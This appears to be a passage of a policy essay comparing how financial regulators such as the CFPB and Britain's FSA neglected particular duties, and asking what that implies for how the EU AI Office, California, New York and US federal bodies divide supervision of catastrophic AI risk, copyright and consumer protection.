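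The CFPB still exists and has kept many of its staff, but it has not been doing much of its job. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (Sweet, 2026) describes it as largely inoperable since Trump's return, with much of its recent activity aimed at undoing its earlier work. Judges could stop the firings and protect its funding, but they could not make its leaders bring cases. *Awaiting the CFPB's next act ahead of Vought's departure* (Wolak, 2026) reports that some states have expanded their own enforcement.

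A separate agency is an easy target because its opponents can focus on it, and one new appointment can stop its work. A small agency devoted to catastrophic AI risk would have the same weakness. It would also antagonize wealthy companies, and it would have no visible results when it succeeded.

But managers could have weakened a consumer unit inside a bank regulator with less notice, by moving its staff to other work, and a court would have had much less to enforce. The CFPB's union and the judges could rely on its separate statute and funding. Britain's arrangement may be more durable, because its prudential supervisor has its own legal duties and also belongs to the Bank of England, which few politicians would try to close.

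### Which duty loses

In the years before the crisis, Britain's combined regulator, the FSA, neglected bank solvency, while American bank supervisors neglected consumer protection. Timing therefore cannot explain which duty each neglected. The FSA had inherited scandals over pensions and mortgage products, which made firms' treatment of customers an urgent concern. American supervisors had long judged themselves by the soundness of banks, although many of their banks failed too.

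The two cases suggest that a combined body may neglect whichever duty its leaders consider less urgent that year. They do not show that this will always be the duty to prevent rare catastrophes. Moving the less urgent duty to a separate body protects it only if the new body has enough staff and leaders who want to do the work.

### Who supervises AI

| Place | Catastrophic risk | Copyright and training data | Consumer protection |
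|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | AI Office checks policies and summaries; rightsholders go to court | Mostly national authorities; the Commission for large platforms |
| California | Attorney General, with incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Mostly federal courts | Attorney General |
| New York, from January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Federal courts | Attorney General |
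| US federal government | Voluntary accord and a task force | Federal courts | Federal Trade Commission |

The European AI Office is the closest to the old FSA, because it polices all three chapters of the Code and the legal duties behind them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, and that it also covers the AI Act's prohibited practices.

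Its complaint channels may lead it to focus on the everyday duties. Anyone can report a suspected breach, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. As in California, an office that relies on complaints will probably hear little about weak biology tests, although a confidential whistleblower channel may bring in some reports of them. Gao also reports lawmaker Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

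At the moment, the opposite could easily happen. Loss of control is the urgent subject after that breach, and copyright may have to wait. The balance could reverse after a few years without a serious incident, because publishers would still be complaining.

Staffing is the more immediate problem. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who wrote the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the safety unit, though the two figures may not count exactly the same staff. A separate European agency for catastrophic risk would need its own lawyers, managers and offices before it added any evaluators. A protected budget and a head with direct access to the top of the Commission would provide some of the benefits of a separate agency for less money.

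The AI Act also has a safeguard that the FSA lacked. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a systemic risk. The office does not have to act on the alert, but it draws attention to the risk even when there has been no recent incident.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, only three weeks after gaining its powers. The office could publish how many requests, staff hours and senior management discussions it devotes to each chapter. The FSA produced its count of seven items in 400 only after RBS had failed, too late to be useful.

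American supervision has the opposite weakness. Copyright judges are not responsible for bioweapons, so copyright cases cannot distract them from that risk, but a danger that falls between agencies may be no one's responsibility. New York's plan is the closest to the British division. Its new office will be part of an established department, which should give it some protection from closure, but it will still compete with bank and insurance supervision for funding and the superintendent's time.
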